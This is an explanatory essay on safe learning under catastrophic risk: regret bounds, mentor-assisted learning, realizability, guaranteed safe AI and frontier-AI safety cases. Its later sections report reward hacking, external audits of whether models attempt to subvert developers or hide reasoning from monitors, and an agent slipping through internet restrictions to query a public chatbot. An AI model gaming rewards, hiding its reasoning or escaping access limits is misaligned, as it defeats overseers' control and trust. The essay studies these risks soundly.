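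These figures assume that the hospital records every fatal error. Suppose the best rule kills 50% of patients and the other nine each kill 60%, but the deaths from one of those nine look natural, so its recorded loss is 0. Exp3's guarantee applies to the recorded losses, so the learner uses rules other than that one at most about 13,600 times on average. The system therefore causes an average of at least 98,600 more deaths than the best rule would have, even though its recorded regret stays within the bound.

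### Actions that can't be undone

The dispatcher can send convoys by a road where she loses half of every cargo, or over an old bridge that nobody has tried. If the bridge is sound, every convoy sent over it arrives. If it isn't, the first crossing brings it down and blocks the valley, and she loses every convoy after that.

Both cases look the same until she tries the bridge, so the probability q that she tries it in the first 500,000 of the million days is the same in both. Her expected regret, measured against making the right choice from the start, is at least about 250,000(1 − q) if the bridge is sound and 250,000q if it isn't. Whatever learning algorithm she uses, her expected regret is therefore at least about 125,000 in one of the cases. To do better, she needs information that doesn't come from crossing, such as an engineer's report or advice from someone who knows the bridge.

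Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In each round the learner sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what he would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of surviving the whole game, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the learner's:

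$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The usual guarantee of sublinear regret is far too weak to ensure safety. Total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. A learner with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe in every round survives a million rounds with probability about $e^{-1000}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

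The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It therefore needs a way to apply the mentor's advice from one situation in another. Plaut and colleagues assume that if two situations are a distance s apart, taking the mentor's action from one in the other adds at most L × s to the risk, for some constant L.

A learner that asks its mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into short sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section, so advice about one section is useless in the next.

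With 10,000 sections, L = 1, and a million rounds, a learner that asks for advice 1,000 times gets none on at least 9,000 sections and is wrong there about half the time. Because the sections are short, each wrong action carries an average risk of only one in 40,000. But the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its probability of surviving them all is about 0.001%.

### Learning from a mentor

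Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and a smoothed adversary chooses the situations. Their learner runs Hedge on a finite approximation of the class and asks for help in two cases:

1. It asks at random with a small fixed probability, and updates Hedge's weights only from these answers.
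2. It asks whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor was seen to take the action that Hedge now proposes.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each mistake. With one measurement per situation and a million rounds, the theorem allows about 100 mistakes with an added risk of 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.01. These figures, like those in the table, are calculated with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

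| Measurements per situation | Added risk of catastrophe, a million rounds | Questions to the mentor | Rounds needed for an added risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | $10^{10}$ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | $10^{42}$ |

When ten measurements describe each situation, the theorem shows little more than that safe learning is possible in principle. A real medical or driving system would use many more measurements, though a better way of describing situations might reduce the number that matter.

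The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If he is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, matching him is worthless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that when there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

Some harms accumulate instead of ending the game. For these, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sums the regret over rounds and interprets the result as the total irreversible damage. Plaut and colleagues prove that their bound also holds for this sum.

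Other approaches get their outside information differently. Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter, and others combined a mentor with Bayesian inference, which requires a prior that includes the true environment, or something close to it, and a posterior the learner can compute. Plaut and colleagues describe two algorithms that satisfy unknown safety constraints without any help. Both need a strictly safe policy at the start, observations of the safety costs, and periodic resets.

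### When the environment is outside the hypotheses

A learner with a prior over possible worlds relies on *realizability*, the assumption that one of its hypotheses describes the environment correctly. Kosoy and Pathak argue that this assumption is especially doubtful for *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals of the people they act for. They treat alignment as largely a learning problem in which several AI systems and their users share a world, and each knows only part of what the others want and will do.

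Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. For example, if H contains every strategy that runs in under a second, a learner that simulates them all needs much longer than a second. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Adding her strategy to H gives Bob more to learn, and his best strategy may fall outside the larger class. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a general and natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against its members. It is still open, despite some partial solutions.

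Realizability can also fail because another agent is more capable than the learner or can predict the learner's actions. An AI system that deals with people and other AI systems should expect both.

The usual remedy is to assume nothing about the environment and compete with the strategy in a given set that does best in hindsight. Kosoy and Pathak object that this becomes hopeless when the set is large. With $K$ = one million arms and $T$ = one million rounds, the regret bound $\sqrt{KT}$ equals the number of rounds. In reinforcement learning, where actions change the state, they report that learning to this standard usually takes more data than any learner could collect. Robust bandits fall between the stochastic and adversarial settings, because each hypothesis specifies only part of the environment and an adversary chooses the rest.

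This is a strong argument against realizability, but much weaker evidence that learning theory can solve alignment. Kosoy and Pathak say only that it's "not unreasonable to imagine" that the theory might help, and call their result a small step. In their model, every arm keeps the same set of possible outcomes for the whole game, so no action can do permanent damage. The learner also knows the reward function from the start, whereas in practice much of the difficulty is finding out what people want.

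### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof called *guaranteed safe AI*. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves either that the system meets the specification in the world model or that its probability of failing to do so is below some limit.

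The world model is the hardest part to defend. Appel and Kosoy make an argument about learning agents that also applies here. An exact description of the real world would need an astronomically large number of states, and the physical world performs far more computation than any agent inside it could reproduce. Designers would therefore have to use an approximation, and realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. A system that searches widely for good plans may well leave those regions, and an attacker would try to push it out of them.

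The risk from an error in the model can easily exceed the proved risk. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of serious harm is below one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, and a 10% chance of serious harm in that case, the total risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the proved bound.

The best reply is that the model needn't be exact, because it can assign a set of possible distributions to whatever its designers can't predict. Kosoy and Pathak cite Dalrymple himself for examples where a single distribution isn't enough. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a self-driving car, physical laws and common habits partly predict how other cars move, while a set of distributions covers the quirks of individual drivers and unknown objects that may come within sensor range.

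The set of events that the world model allows has to be wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough that some useful plan can be proved safe. If other drivers may do anything physically possible, no car on the road is provably safe, because someone can always swerve into it. Formal guarantees therefore look most practical where engineers can confine a system's effects, as with a pump that physically can't deliver more than a certain dose. It is much harder to see what the world model would be for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

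### Safety cases

Aviation and nuclear power use *safety cases* and, like most safety-critical industries, don't rely on a single proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines safety cases as reports that use evidence to argue systematically that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly requires a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. A theorem or a test result can be part of the evidence, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and a case for one context doesn't automatically apply in another.

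On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unprecedented complexity.

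The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside or outside the company. They recommend repairing training environments so that a model doesn't earn reward for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. As with the hospital's records, a learner trained on a faulty score gets better at the wrong thing.

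*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure for approving a training run. Another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

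In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the reliance on lists of risks. A list can't include a danger nobody has thought of, and an incomplete world model has the same weakness. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons.

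Outside assessors may find some of what the company missed. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026, for work that it says complements its safety cases. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess these claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
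- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claims about tests and internal use depend on the claim about detection, because a model that can hide its reasoning may have a clean record. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may say how these removals affect what readers can judge. The blogger welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

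### Whether to demand protection in the worst case

The strongest objection to worst-case standards is that a general AI system may be unable to meet them and still be useful. Anyone can type anything into a general assistant, and the effects of its answers depend on what people do with them. An assistant that had to be harmless for every user and every purpose could hardly answer a question about chemistry. A developer who insisted on that standard might lose customers to one who didn't, which would make nobody safer. People also accept aircraft and medicines that sometimes kill, because the alternatives are worse.

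A dispute over OpenAI's training runs shows where this objection is weakest. The blogger thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who argues that training should go ahead only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is the laboratory's problem. Thezvi replies that some interference is acceptable if the damage stays well within what OpenAI could pay for, and OpenAI does pay, but that unlimited damage, such as wrecking the internet, is "a very different situation". On this view, average performance is a reasonable standard for harms that money can repair, and worst-case protection is justified only for harms that it can't.

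For those harms, a planner can assume an adversary of limited power and specify the limits, such as how many losses he can change, how many past choices he remembers or how precisely he can choose an input. Each of these limits makes possible some guarantee that would be impossible without it, and the planner can often calculate in advance how much performance she will give up for the protection.

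The limits that a guarantee assumes also need evidence. In September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Any guarantee that assumed the agent had no internet access stopped applying, even if its proof was sound. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, require a plan for pausing all affected runs when a newly discovered flaw could invalidate the safety case, but such a plan works only if someone discovers the flaw before the harm is irreversible.
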